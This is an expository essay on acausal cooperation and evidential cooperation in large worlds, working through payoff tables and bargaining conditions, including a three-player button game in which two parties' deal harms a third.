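# Counterfactuals for acausal cooperation when some parties gain from others' defection

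## Why correlated agents might cooperate without any contact

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or otherwise affect one another. Each cooperates because it expects agents who reason as it does to make the same choice. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and it depends on *acausal influence*, which is how much more likely an agent thinks another agent is to act a certain way, given that the first agent does so too. Most writing on the subject deals with groups in which everyone gains if everyone cooperates. The problem is harder when two agents make a third worse off by cooperating with each other. The third agent wants them not to cooperate, but its own choice may be evidence about theirs.

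The usual model of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with two bank robbers in separate cells and a prosecutor who makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other robber, and confessing counts as *defecting*, or refusing one's part in a cooperative deal. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent.

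### What would happen if I defected?

The case for confessing looks weaker when the two prisoners think alike. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version of the game, the *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, played for money by an agent and her twin. The two sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The twin's payoffs mirror the agent's, which are as follows:

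| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To choose, the agent has to ask what would happen if she did otherwise. The answer is a *counterfactual*. Three decision theories lead to different counterfactuals, depending on what the agent holds fixed while she imagines changing her act.

Under causal decision theory, the agent holds fixed everything that her act does not cause, including her twin's choice. If the twin cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth *q* × $1,000,000 on average, and defecting is worth *q* × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Since *q* is the same whichever she chooses, defecting is worth $1,000 more, even if she is certain that her twin will do exactly what she does.

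Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats her own choice as evidence about her twin's. She uses one probability that the twin cooperates given that she cooperates, *a*, and another given that she defects, *b*. Her expected payoff is *a* × $1,000,000 if she cooperates and *b* × $1,000,000 plus $1,000 if she defects, so cooperating is better whenever *a* − *b* is more than 0.001. The difference *a* − *b* is her acausal influence over her twin. It is 1 for an exact copy, which is far more than she needs with these stakes.

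In functional decision theory, the agent treats herself as settling the output of a decision procedure and asks which output would be best. Her twin runs the same procedure, so whatever she does, her twin does too. She therefore compares only two cases, a million dollars each if both cooperate and a thousand dollars each if both defect, and she cooperates. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) calls the link between such agents subjunctive dependence, a logical link of the kind that makes two calculators agree.

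The evidential and the functional theorist both cooperate with the twin, but they disagree in other cases. Suppose a gene caused both a liking for cigarettes and cancer, while smoking itself did no harm. Deciding to smoke would be bad news about one's genes, so the simplest reading of the evidential theory advises against it. The functional theorist smokes, because the choice and the disease do not result from the same decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares object on these grounds that evidential theorists count spurious correlations, and that causal theorists wrongly dismiss some correlations as spurious. They also concede that their own functional theory brings new conceptual problems. Near-copies are difficult for it because there is no settled rule for when two slightly different procedures count as the same one, whereas an evidential theorist can use a smaller *a* − *b*.

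### From twenty friends to distant civilisations

The argument for cooperating with agents similar to oneself is older than functional decision theory. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried it on his friends in 1983, for a column in *Scientific American*. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints the letter he sent to twenty of them. Each was to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect), and that reply would be their move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would earn $3 apiece, two defectors would earn $1 apiece, and a defector paired with a cooperator would earn $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would therefore receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

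Hofstadter reasoned that if logic dictates an answer, it dictates the same answer to everybody, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Rational players can therefore expect all C's or all D's, and they do better with all C's, which gives each player $57 rather than $19. He called players *superrational* if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on it, and so on. He denied that this needed any odd sort of causation, since a player who changes her mind revises her picture of what is in the other players' envelopes without affecting the contents.

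Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so defectors collected $43 each and cooperators $15. Even the cooperators disappointed Hofstadter, because one had flipped a coin and another did not want to go on record as a defector. The most instructive reply came from Scott Buresh. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he inferred that six or seven people would cooperate, and calculated that he would then earn about three times as much by defecting. He had used his own thinking to predict everyone else's, but held that prediction fixed while he compared his options. Hofstadter objected that the prediction should have changed with the option Buresh was considering.

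Suppose a player expects each of the others to match her choice, whichever letter she sends, with probability *p*. Her expected winnings per opponent are 3*p* dollars if she cooperates and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) if she defects, so cooperating is better only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The twins in the million-dollar game need only 50.05%. Twenty clever people who argue heatedly about the right answer may well fall short of 71%, so an evidential theorist among them could reasonably have defected.

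Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) extends the argument from friends to strangers whom one will never meet. It begins with a simpler game for twenty players, in which sending C gives each other player $2 and sending D gives the sender $5. Exact copies must all choose alike, and near-copies, who differ in some childhood memory or in the typeface of the letter they received, almost certainly will. The correlation weakens as the differences grow, but weak influence over many agents adds up. Cooperating costs a player $5 and brings her, on average, 19 × $2 times her acausal influence over each of the others, so it pays once that influence exceeds 5/38, or about 13%. With 2,000 players, the threshold falls to about 0.125%.

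The universe probably extends far beyond what anyone can observe or reach. If it is large enough, some of its inhabitants face choices like ours and think about them as we do, but want quite different things. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. It can either add 1 unit to its own cause or add 100 units to the causes of others by founding a society that lives happily and makes art and science. Somewhere out of reach, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of interesting things but also of misery, which it could easily relieve. If the first agent helps the second's cause, it has reason to expect that the second will help the first's.

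Later writers call this proposal *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL. It says that agents in a very large universe should promote each other's values because their decisions are correlated. Despite its name, ECL does not require evidential decision theory, and Oesterheld thinks most non-causal decision theories will support it. An agent may have reason to help another that could never help it, because its decision to help is evidence that a third agent, which it cannot help, is helping it.

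Distance helps the argument for cooperating, because the argument weakens as an agent learns what the others will do. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an almost perfect record of prediction tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The player's own choice is then hardly evidence of what the others will do, and the case for cooperating collapses. (Some theorists answer that an agent should choose as it would have wanted to before it heard the news, which is the idea behind updateless choice.) People on Earth usually know a good deal about each other already, but an agent knows so little about distant civilisations that its own reasoning may be among its better clues to how they will act.

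### The causal theorist's objection

Philosophers disagree about whether acausal influence should count as a reason. One of Hofstadter's defectors, Sidney Nagel, gave the causal theorist's argument: "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Nagel lost sleep over the decision but could find no way to justify cooperating. If the other players' choices are fixed, defecting raises a player's payoff whatever those choices are.

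In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economist Giacomo Bonanno locates the disagreement more exactly, in what a player may believe about the other's choice. He defines a choice as rational if it is the best one given the chooser's preferences and beliefs. If a player believes that the other will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects, then cooperating is rational. Anyone who thinks otherwise has to object to the belief, as the philosophers William Harper and Robert Stalnaker do. On their view, a game of this kind comes with the assumption that the players choose independently. Bonanno turns this assumption into a condition on beliefs. When a player supposes that she had acted differently, she must keep the same beliefs about what the other player might do. If she supposed that the other's act would change with hers, she would be crediting herself with a power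 she knows she lacks.

Defenders of cooperation reply that they don't claim one twin's act can cause the other's. The twins' acts agree because the same way of reasoning produces both, and Levinstein and Soares argue that a counterfactual should respect this connection as it respects a causal one. Causal theorists ask what an act would bring about, while defenders of cooperation ask what kind of world they would be in if they acted that way.

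The same dispute has run for decades over Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if he foresaw that she would take only that box, and nothing if he foresaw that she would take both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player in a prisoner's dilemma can be seen as facing this choice. In the twins' game, the twin's cooperation corresponds to the million, and defecting corresponds to taking the extra thousand. Those who take one box tend to get rich, and the commentary *On Functional Decision Theory* identifies this as the intuition that drives Yudkowsky and Soares, who judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how well it serves the agent. A causal theorist can grant that one-boxers are richer and still insist that each of them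 gave up $1,000. In a 2014 survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured two boxes and 20% favoured one, with specialists in decision theory especially inclined towards two. The encyclopedia's entry, revised in October 2025, still reports committed people on each side.

A strict causal decision theorist who cares only about its own payoff will refuse to give up any of that payoff for an acausal deal, whoever else is in it. The puzzle about third parties therefore arises only for agents who take their acausal influence into account.

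### When someone else wants the cooperation to fail

The prisoner's dilemma has always included a third party who gains from defection. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García (2014), in *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?*, point out that the prosecutor wants confessions and bargains with each prisoner separately to get them, so the two-person game really has at least three people in it. If both prisoners stay silent, the prosecutor loses two convictions.

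Price cartels are a more familiar case. The firms cooperate by keeping prices high, and each is tempted to undercut the rest. Van der Iest, Dijkstra and Stokman (2011) observe in *Not 'Just the two of us'* that customers gain when a firm undercuts. They contrast the cartel with fishermen who share a fishing ground and do best if all keep to their quotas. Customers want the fishermen's cooperation to last because it preserves the supply of fish. The two dilemmas can have identical payoffs for the players, so those payoffs don't show whether cooperation is good for anybody else.

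Outsiders cannot safely count on the players' scruples either. Van der Iest and colleagues had students play one-shot dilemmas for a few dollars, with a bystander whose payment depended on the result. In their first study, 18% cooperated when that hurt the bystander and 39% when it made no difference to the bystander, which suggests concern for the bystander. But in their second study, which also measured motives, even prosocial participants defected no more often when cooperation would hurt the bystander than they did in an ordinary dilemma. In *Conspiracy Against the Public*, an experiment with repeated play, subjects cooperated more when it hurt a third party.

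The bystander in these experiments has no decision to make. Suppose instead that the bystander is a large customer of the cartel and must decide whether to do the firms a favour at its own expense. At the same time, the firms are deciding whether to do the customer a favour and whether to keep their prices high. Nobody can communicate, but the customer knows that the firms' managers think about such choices much as it does. If the customer grants the favour, it should expect favours from the firms, but perhaps also that they will keep their prices high, which would hurt it. If it refuses, it may lose the firms' help but benefit from a price war.

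In ECL, the customer's counterpart is a *harmed party*, an agent whom others make worse off by cooperating with each other. For example, two distant civilisations might each be glad to fill part of their own world with something the other values but a third abhors. Oesterheld hopes that everyone will be better off if everyone is friendly, but it isn't obvious that this includes the third. Whether the third should join in, and on what terms, depends on whether it thinks the other two would still cooperate with each other if it refused. The usual method of looking for acausal deals, which Lukas Finnveden described in 2023, assumes that they would not.

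## The usual procedure for finding a deal, and the baseline it assumes

In the twins' game both players have the same two options, so it is obvious which of the twin's acts matches the agent's own. Agents in distant parts of the universe will rarely be in such similar circumstances. Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with three players who reason alike and can send each other cake, but cannot talk. Player 1 owns a strawberry cake and a vanilla cake, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 owns three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. Player 3 owns one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. All three would be better off if player 1 ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry, and player 3 with two vanilla. But infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off, and what each player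 has to send depends on the division. Player 1 need not send anything to reach the one above. If she does send player 2 some strawberry cake, it is unclear what she should expect in return, or from whom.

### Choosing how to choose

One way around the problem is to describe the choice more abstractly. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, by Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, gives an example of three agents who think very much alike but have different options. One can either clap her hands, which sends money to another agent, or do nothing. If she thinks of these options as giving and keeping, the other agents' options fit the same description, and her choice becomes evidence about theirs.

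"Give or keep" doesn't settle how much to give, though. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, proposes a more abstract choice still, which is whether to decide by a certain procedure. An agent who follows it tries to approximate these steps:

1. Consider everyone else who is deciding what to do.
2. Look for a *joint policy*, a list saying what each party is to do, that the agent expects to serve her values better than simply pursuing them with no thought of acausal cooperation. For this she has to estimate how much more likely the others are to follow a similar procedure if she follows this one.
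3. Check that every other party would also expect to do better under the policy. For this she has to estimate how much influence each of them thinks it has over her and over the rest.
4. Among the policies that pass, choose one that is Pareto-optimal (no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off), that shares the gains fairly, and that is easy to coordinate on. It might be a natural point for separate reasoners to settle on, or it might still work if they settle on slightly different policies.

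Influence here has the same meaning as in the twins' game, and it depends on the deciding agent's own probabilities. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* shows that two evidential decision theorists can therefore reasonably assign themselves different amounts of influence over each other. If Alice has already learned a lot about Bob's choice, she has little influence over him. Bob, who knows nothing about Alice's choice, may still estimate that he has considerable influence over her.

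The procedure is abstract because an agent's reason for adopting it should not depend on who she is. It recommends departing from her usual conduct only when she expects that to serve her values, a reason that applies equally well to agents with quite different values and powers. Finnveden infers that her choice to follow the procedure is plausibly analogous to another agent's choice to follow it, even if following it leads them to do quite different things. If so, she may have a lot of influence over whether others use the procedure, even when she would have little over any particular act of theirs. If no agent has any influence over another, following the procedure means that each pursues her own values.

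Finnveden is unsure how much of this works in practice. Everyone would be guessing at what the others believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. It is also unclear whether one person's rough attempt at the procedure is evidence about what far more sophisticated agents do with a refined version. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, finds that the estimates themselves are circular. To know how likely Bob is to do his part if she does hers, Alice has to work out what a similar but not identical reasoner would conclude, while Bob is trying to do the same for her. They can't settle the probabilities before making any choices, because settling them already involves some choosing. Finnveden's examples avoid this problem by stipulating how much influence each party has.

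### When two parties can make a deal

Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Alice thinks Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to follow the procedure if she does, and Bob thinks the same about Alice. Paying costs Alice $1 and adds 50 percentage points to her chance of receiving $3, so she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Bob expects the same gain, so under the procedure both pay. The gain is the same whether Alice thinks her paying raises Bob's chance of paying from 0% to 50% or from 40% to 90%, because in the second case she would have had a 40% chance of receiving $3 without paying. With these stakes, a deal is worthwhile whenever the influence (the increase in the other's chance of paying) is above one third.

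Now suppose Alice's dollar is worth $5 to Bob, while Bob can send her any amount at face value. They still choose without seeing what the other does, and each still has 50 points of influence. If the policy tells Bob to send *t* dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5*t* − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − *t*. Both expect to gain when *t* is between $2 and $2.50. The range is narrow because every extra dollar costs Bob a full dollar but is worth only 50 cents to Alice in expectation. Finnveden suggests that the most natural policy gives both the same expected gain, which happens at about $2.33, where each expects about $0.17. If both follow the policy, Alice ends up $1.33 ahead and Bob $2.67. Bargaining theory offers other standards of fairness besides equal expected gains.

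The general condition for a deal follows from the same two sums. Let *r* be Alice's influence over Bob as she sees it, and *s* Bob's influence over Alice as he sees it. Under the policy, Alice gives up *x* so that Bob gains *X*, and Bob gives up *y* so that Alice gains *Y*. Alice expects a net gain if *rY* > *x*, and Bob expects one if *sX* > *y*.

Suppose also that Bob can scale his contribution up or down by a factor *k*, which changes his cost and Alice's benefit in proportion. The two requirements become *rkY* > *x* and *sX* > *ky*. Alice therefore needs *k* to be more than *x*/(*rY*), and Bob needs it to be less than *sX*/*y*. Some value of *k* satisfies both exactly when Alice's minimum is below Bob's maximum, which rearranges to:

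*r* × *s* × (*X*/*x*) × (*Y*/*y*) > 1

So a deal exists if the product of the two influences and the two benefit-to-cost ratios is more than 1. In the symmetric game the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 × 3 = 2.25. In the asymmetric game it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, which is just enough.

The condition doesn't require comparing a gain to Alice with a gain to Bob. If Alice doubled the scale on which she measures her own welfare, *x* and *Y* would both double and the product would stay the same. But it depends on at least one party being able to adjust its contribution. If Bob could send Alice only $1 or nothing in the asymmetric game, the product would still be 1.25, but Alice would expect to lose 50 cents by paying.

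### Many agents of each kind

Finnveden imagines that Alice wants only paperclips, and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob, who lives out of her reach, wants only staples and can make either for $6. Alice can therefore make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, and Bob can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up. If each has 10 percentage points of influence over the other, multiplying their influence by these exchange rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is far too little for a deal. In a large universe, however, there are probably others like Alice and Bob.

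But suppose that the universe contains huge numbers of paperclip-lovers in Alice's position and staple-lovers in Bob's. Each still has 10 points of influence over every member of the other group, and 20 points over every other member of its own. Alice's own output is now a negligible part of what she cares about. The main drawback of following the deal is that it makes other paperclip-lovers more likely to follow it too, and so to make fewer paperclips.

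Let there be *m* paperclip-lovers and *n* staple-lovers, and let *R* and *S* be the influence that members of each group have over their own kind. Alice expects to gain if *n* × *rY* > *m* × *Rx*, and Bob if *m* × *sX* > *n* × *Sy*. If one group can scale its contribution, the same steps as before lead to:

(*r* × *s*)/(*R* × *S*) × (*X*/*x*) × (*Y*/*y*) > 1

For the paperclips and staples this is 0.01/0.04 × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible. If the groups are the same size, each staple-lover would have to make between 2 and 3 paperclips for every 6 staples that a paperclip-lover makes. If there were twice as many staple-lovers as paperclip-lovers, each would have to make between 1 and 1.5. Group size affects the terms of the deal but not whether one exists, provided that everyone agrees on the sizes. They may not agree, since agents who treat their own existence as evidence will tend to think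 their own kind is more common. The original condition is the special case with one agent of each kind, because Alice is then the only agent who shares her values, and her influence over herself is 1.

This result removes one worry about ECL, that influence over distant strangers is too weak to matter. If every influence in the example were a thousand times smaller, the answer would still be 1.5, as long as the groups were large enough for each agent's own output to remain negligible. The numerical model in Nguyen and Aldred's *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* has the same feature. Among a million agents, 10,000 share your values. You can take $1 for your own values or have $3 divided equally among everyone's. Your influence is 0.2 of a percentage point over agents who share your values and 0.1 over those who don't. Taking the dollar is worth about $21 to your values, nearly all of it from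 like-minded agents who also take theirs. Sharing is worth about $30, nearly all of it from agents with other values. Sharing remains better until your influence over agents with other values falls to about a third of your influence over those who share yours.

Treutlein derives a similar condition in a different way. In his model, an agent weights what it would gain from other kinds of agent by how common it believes they are, and what it would lose from compromise by how common it believes its own kind is. An agent certain that everyone else is of its own kind has nobody to trade with.

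The result then depends on how much influence an agent has over those with other values, compared with those who share its own. Finnveden discusses this in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, for people who mainly want to create good futures and people who mainly want to prevent suffering. The argument for cooperating is almost the same whichever values one starts from, which suggests that the two influences are similar in size. But a decision may be evidence mainly about agents who are especially similar to the one deciding, and shared values may be an important part of that similarity. His rough guess is that his choices provide at least 10% as much evidence about people with other values as about people with his own.

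If 10% were the true figure on both sides, the product of the two benefit-to-cost ratios would have to exceed 100, but for the paperclip and staple makers it is only 6. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. For this kind of reason, he doubts that ECL should guide what humans do. Nobody knows how to measure the ratio, so whether real civilisations could meet the condition is an open question.

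### What refusing is compared with

All these calculations assume that if the other party doesn't follow the deal, it simply pursues its own values. Alice's influence over Bob is the amount by which her following the procedure raises the chance that he follows it too. The procedure considers only two options for each agent, following it or pursuing their own values, so it leaves out the possibility that Bob drops his deal with Alice to make a different one with somebody else.

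A *baseline* is an assumption about what the other parties would do if one party refused. The procedure uses the *all-refuse baseline*, which assumes that nobody cooperates if one party refuses. When influence is less than 1, Alice's refusal only makes Bob more likely to refuse, but if he does, he still cooperates with nobody.

Treutlein's basic bargaining model makes the same assumption a rule. A compromise takes effect only if all players accept it: "If one player disagrees, everyone plays their disagreement action." The resulting payoffs are the *disagreement point*, and he measures each player's gains relative to it. Treutlein considers the all-or-nothing rule a defect of the model, because some agents in ECL could ignore the rest and cooperate among themselves.

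Oesterheld had a similar doubt in 2017. He proposed that a fair compromise should give everyone the same gain, and first measured this gain as the difference between full compromise and no compromise. He then questioned whether that was the right comparison. One alternative he mentioned was to compare a compromise among everyone with a compromise among everyone except the agent whose gain is being measured.

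With only two parties, the all-refuse baseline causes no problems. If Alice refuses, Bob has nobody else to cooperate with, so she can reasonably expect him to pursue only his own values, as the baseline assumes. She also wants his help, so the prospect of losing it gives her a reason to do her part.

The baseline can also be sound with three parties. In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice has 50 points of influence over Bob, Bob has the same over Carol, and Carol has the same over Alice, with no influence in the other direction. If Alice pays Bob, that is evidence only that Bob will pay Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she pays Carol, that is evidence that Bob will pay Alice, and she expects to gain $0.50. So the best policy is for each to pay the person who has influence over them. If one of the three dropped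 out, the other two could not make a deal, because in every pair one has no influence over the other and the product in the two-party condition is zero.

If two of the parties could still cooperate without the third, the all-refuse baseline may be a poor prediction of what they would do if the third refused. If their cooperation harms the third party, the baseline also gives that party the wrong incentive, since it would welcome a world in which nobody cooperates. Finnveden acknowledges that his procedure may use the wrong counterfactual, and that a better version would have to let agents look for other deals that suit them more. He illustrates the problem with a game in which three players each have a button, where he thinks his procedure clearly gives the wrong answer.

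## Where the usual reasoning tells the harmed party to defect

The usual procedure doesn't check for harmed parties, so a joint policy can pass even when two of the parties could make a separate deal that leaves the third much worse off. Treutlein assumes in his bargaining model that some outcome gives every player more than the disagreement point, since a player with nothing to gain would have no reason to take part. Finnveden's button game satisfies this assumption because all three players could end up with a dollar each. The problem shows up only when one considers what two of the players could do without the third.

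### Finding the harmed party

To find a harmed party, one has to look at the deals that subgroups could make without everyone else:

1. List every subgroup that has at least two members and leaves at least one party out.
2. For each subgroup, work out whether its members would expect to gain by dealing only with each other. This depends on their influence over one another as well as on the stakes.
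3. For each deal that passes, compare what every outsider gets if the subgroup carries it out with what that outsider gets if the members simply pursue their own values. An outsider who does worse is a harmed party.

Three parties form only three such subgroups, but ten form 1,012, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. The search could start with the clusters described in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk (MSR is an older name for ECL). The post describes value systems clustering around shared priorities, so that four might work on one project while another four work on a different one. Deals within a cluster are the most likely to happen without everyone else, and the parties most at risk are those who dislike the cluster's shared priorities.

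The third step is easy when effects add up. Treutlein calls a player's utility *additively separable* if it is a sum of contributions, one from each player's action. An outsider can then work out how much each member's part in the deal would raise or lower the outsider's own utility, and add up these effects. Additive separability is a natural assumption for agents who live too far apart to interfere with each other, but it doesn't fit every value system. Someone who cares about the average happiness of all beings in the universe can't judge what happens in one region without knowing about the rest. For such an outsider, one has to assess the subgroup's actions together.

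The test applies to deals rather than single acts, because the same act can be good or bad news depending on why the agent chose it. CLR imagines a project that most value systems favour but that is slightly bad for a minority. The minority may still gain overall from how the people working on it choose projects, if those people would also help the minority whenever they were best placed to do so, but it may lose overall if they picked the project only because it was popular. A compromise meant to include everyone can therefore still have a harmed party.

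### Three players with a button each

Finnveden's game has three players, *i*, *j* and *k*, and each has a button:

- *i*'s button takes $1 from *i* and $1 from *k*, and gives $3 to *j*.
- *j*'s button takes $1 from *j* and $1 from *k*, and gives $3 to *i*.
- *k*'s button takes $1 from *k*, and gives $1 each to *i* and *j*.

Any player can also send money to any other, dollar for dollar. In terms of ECL, *i* and *j* are like two distant civilisations that can each cheaply make something the other values and *k* dislikes, while *k* can cheaply make something they both value. Before any money changes hands, the payoffs are:

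| Who presses | *i* | *j* | *k* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| *i* only | −$1 | $3 | −$1 | $1 |
| *j* only | $3 | −$1 | −$1 | $1 |
| *k* only | $1 | $1 | −$1 | $1 |
| *i* and *j* | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| *i* and *k* | $0 | $4 | −$2 | $2 |
| *j* and *k* | $4 | $0 | −$2 | $2 |
| All three | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |

Every press adds $1 to the total, and sending money adds nothing. The three players together can therefore never have more than $3.

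The test picks out one harmed party, *k*. Players *i* and *j* can each give up $1 to bring the other $3, the same stakes that Alice and Bob faced in the symmetric game, so both gain from a deal if each has more than one third influence over the other. If they carry it out, *k* loses $2. Neither of the other two pairs can make a deal that benefits both players. Pressing *i*'s button costs both *i* and *k* money, and pressing *k*'s button costs *k* $1 and gives *i* $1. The same is true of *j* and *k*.

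In what follows, "the pair" means *i* and *j*, and each of them is confident that the other will choose as it does.

### Why no three-way deal suits everyone

The pair can get $4 between them by pressing their own buttons and ignoring *k*, so they will want at least that much from any deal that includes *k*. If *k* measures a deal against a world with no cooperation, it will want at least $0. The three therefore want at least $4 in total, but a deal that includes *k* gives them only $3 to share.

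Sending money doesn't help. If all three press, the pair have $6 and *k* has lost $3. The pair can hand over up to $2 and still keep the $4 they could have had anyway, but that leaves *k* at −$1, and bringing *k* back to zero would take $3. *k* also can't pay them to leave their buttons alone, because they would want $4 and *k* stands to lose only $2.

Finnveden notes that his procedure, followed to the letter, would predict a deal that leaves all three players with more than $0. The obvious candidate is an equal split, in which everyone presses, *i* and *j* each send *k* $2, and each player finishes with $1. This deal is Pareto-optimal, easy to settle on, and better for everyone than if nobody cooperated. But *i* and *j* would each give up a dollar to include *k*.

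Being a harmed party doesn't rule out a deal. Suppose that *i*'s and *j*'s buttons each took only 25 cents from *k*. The pair could still make $2 each without *k*, who would then lose 50 cents. If all three pressed, the total would be $4.50, which they could divide so that *i* and *j* got $2.10 each and *k* got 30 cents. The pair would do better than they could alone, and *k* would do better than with no cooperation.

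In games like this one, such a division exists whenever the pair's own deal harms *k* by less than the extra value *k* creates by joining. With 25-cent losses, the harm is 50 cents and the extra value is $1. In Finnveden's version, the harm is $2 and the extra value is still $1, so every division leaves someone with a complaint. Treutlein constructs a three-player game with the same difficulty.

### Why *i* would leave *k* out

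Finnveden doesn't expect the equal split to happen, because *i* has a better option. It can reason that if it cooperates with *j* and disregards *k*, then *j* will probably do the same, and *j*'s help is all it wants. *j* is in the same position and can reason the same way about *i*. The argument that supports cooperation between twins therefore supports leaving *k* out, which gives *i* and *j* $2 each instead of $1.

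The usual procedure leaves this option out, and *i* does better with it than with either of the two that the procedure considers.

Finnveden allows for one exception. In a wider setting, *i* might care that people treat each other fairly, and a deal that leaves *k* below zero might count as unfair. One reason to care is that *i* may be the harmed party in other deals. Suppose that *i* chooses a general policy for many games like this one, that everyone else adopts the same policy, and that *i* is in *k*'s position in a fraction *p* of the games. Leaving the harmed party out brings *i* $2 when it is in another position and loses it $2 when it is in *k*'s, for an average of 2 − 4*p* dollars. Equal splits bring it $1 every time, so they are better for *i* if it expects to be the harmed party in more than a quarter of the games. If it were equally likely to be in any of the three positions, leaving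 the harmed party out would bring it only about 67 cents on average.

But in the single game that Finnveden describes, *i* already knows its position and would have to set that knowledge aside, as in updateless choice. CLR is sceptical of this approach to this kind of cooperation. An agent that commits to such a policy because it suspects it will gain has little reason to think that agents who suspect they will lose will commit too. In this game, *k* would like everyone to be bound by a policy of equal splits, but it can infer little from that preference about what *i* and *j* will do.

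### Why *k* refuses even a deal that would help it

The pair can still gain from *k*, because its button brings them each a dollar. Suppose that all three press and that *i* and *j* each send *k* 75 cents. They finish with $2.25 each and *k* finishes with −$1.50. *i* and *j* are each 25 cents better off, and *k* is 50 cents better off, than if the pair press and disregard *k*. The deal divides the extra dollar that *k*'s button creates, so all three seem to have a reason to accept it.

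Whether *k* accepts depends on what it thinks would happen if it refused. An alternative to the all-refuse baseline is the *others-unchanged baseline*, which assumes that if one party refuses, all the others act exactly as they would have if it had accepted. *i* and *j* would then still press their buttons and send *k* the money.

| | *i* | *j* | *k* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the deal | $2.25 | $2.25 | −$1.50 | $3 |
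| *k* refuses, all-refuse baseline | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| *k* refuses, others-unchanged baseline | $1.25 | $1.25 | −$0.50 | $2 |

*k* refuses under both baselines. Under the all-refuse baseline, *k* expects its refusal to stop the pair from harming it, so it compares −$1.50 with $0, and refusing is better by $1.50. Under the others-unchanged baseline, it compares −$1.50 with −$0.50, and refusing is better by $1, which is what it costs *k* to press its own button.

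No larger payment that the pair would accept would change the result. Under the others-unchanged baseline, *k* receives the payment whether or not it presses, so refusing is always $1 better. Under the all-refuse baseline, *k* would accept if the pair sent it more than $3 in total, but that would leave them less than $3 between them, and they can have $4 without *k*.

These two baselines are the extremes of a single calculation. Let *t* be the total payment to *k*, and let *c* be *k*'s influence over each of the other two, on the usual assumption that anyone who doesn't follow the deal cooperates with nobody. If they both follow the deal, *k* loses $2 to their buttons and gains *t*. Pressing its own button costs *k* $1. By following the deal, *k* therefore expects to gain

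*c* × (*t* − 2) − 1

With no influence, this is −$1 for any payment, as under the others-unchanged baseline. With full influence and a payment of $1.50, it is −$1.50, as under the all-refuse baseline.

The pair will never pay more than $2, so *t* − 2 is never positive, and *k* expects to lose at least $1 whatever its influence. For any payment below $2, more influence makes the deal look worse to *k*. Evidence that the others are doing their part is good news for an agent in an ordinary deal, but here it means the pair are probably pressing their buttons, which costs *k* more than they pay it.

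If *k* refuses in the hope that *i* and *j* will give up too, *i* and *j* can still conclude that they should press their buttons. Under the others-unchanged baseline, they do press, which is correct, but they also keep paying. If they can foresee that *k* will refuse, they have no reason to pay. They will probably press and send nothing, which leaves *k* at −$2.

Refusing then costs *k* 50 cents compared with the deal, and costs *i* and *j* 25 cents each. The dollar that *k*'s button would have added is never created, although many ways of dividing it would leave all three better off. A different counterfactual for *k* would have to prevent this loss.

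### When refusing is right

Sometimes a harmed party should refuse to cooperate. If *k* had no button, *i* and *j* would still press theirs and *k* would still lose $2, but *k* could offer them only money, and sending money creates no value. At best, *k* would get back what it sent, and with less than full influence it should expect less. It might have a moral complaint against *i* and *j*, but the three would have no gain to share.

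The same is true if *k* has a button but pressing it costs too much. The pair gain $2 from *k*'s button, so they would never pay more than $2 for it. If it cost *k* $1.80, pressing would still add 20 cents to the total, and a payment between $1.80 and $2 could leave everyone better off than if the pair pressed alone. If it cost *k* $3, pressing would reduce the total by $1, and any payment that covered *k*'s loss would leave the pair worse off than if they pressed alone.

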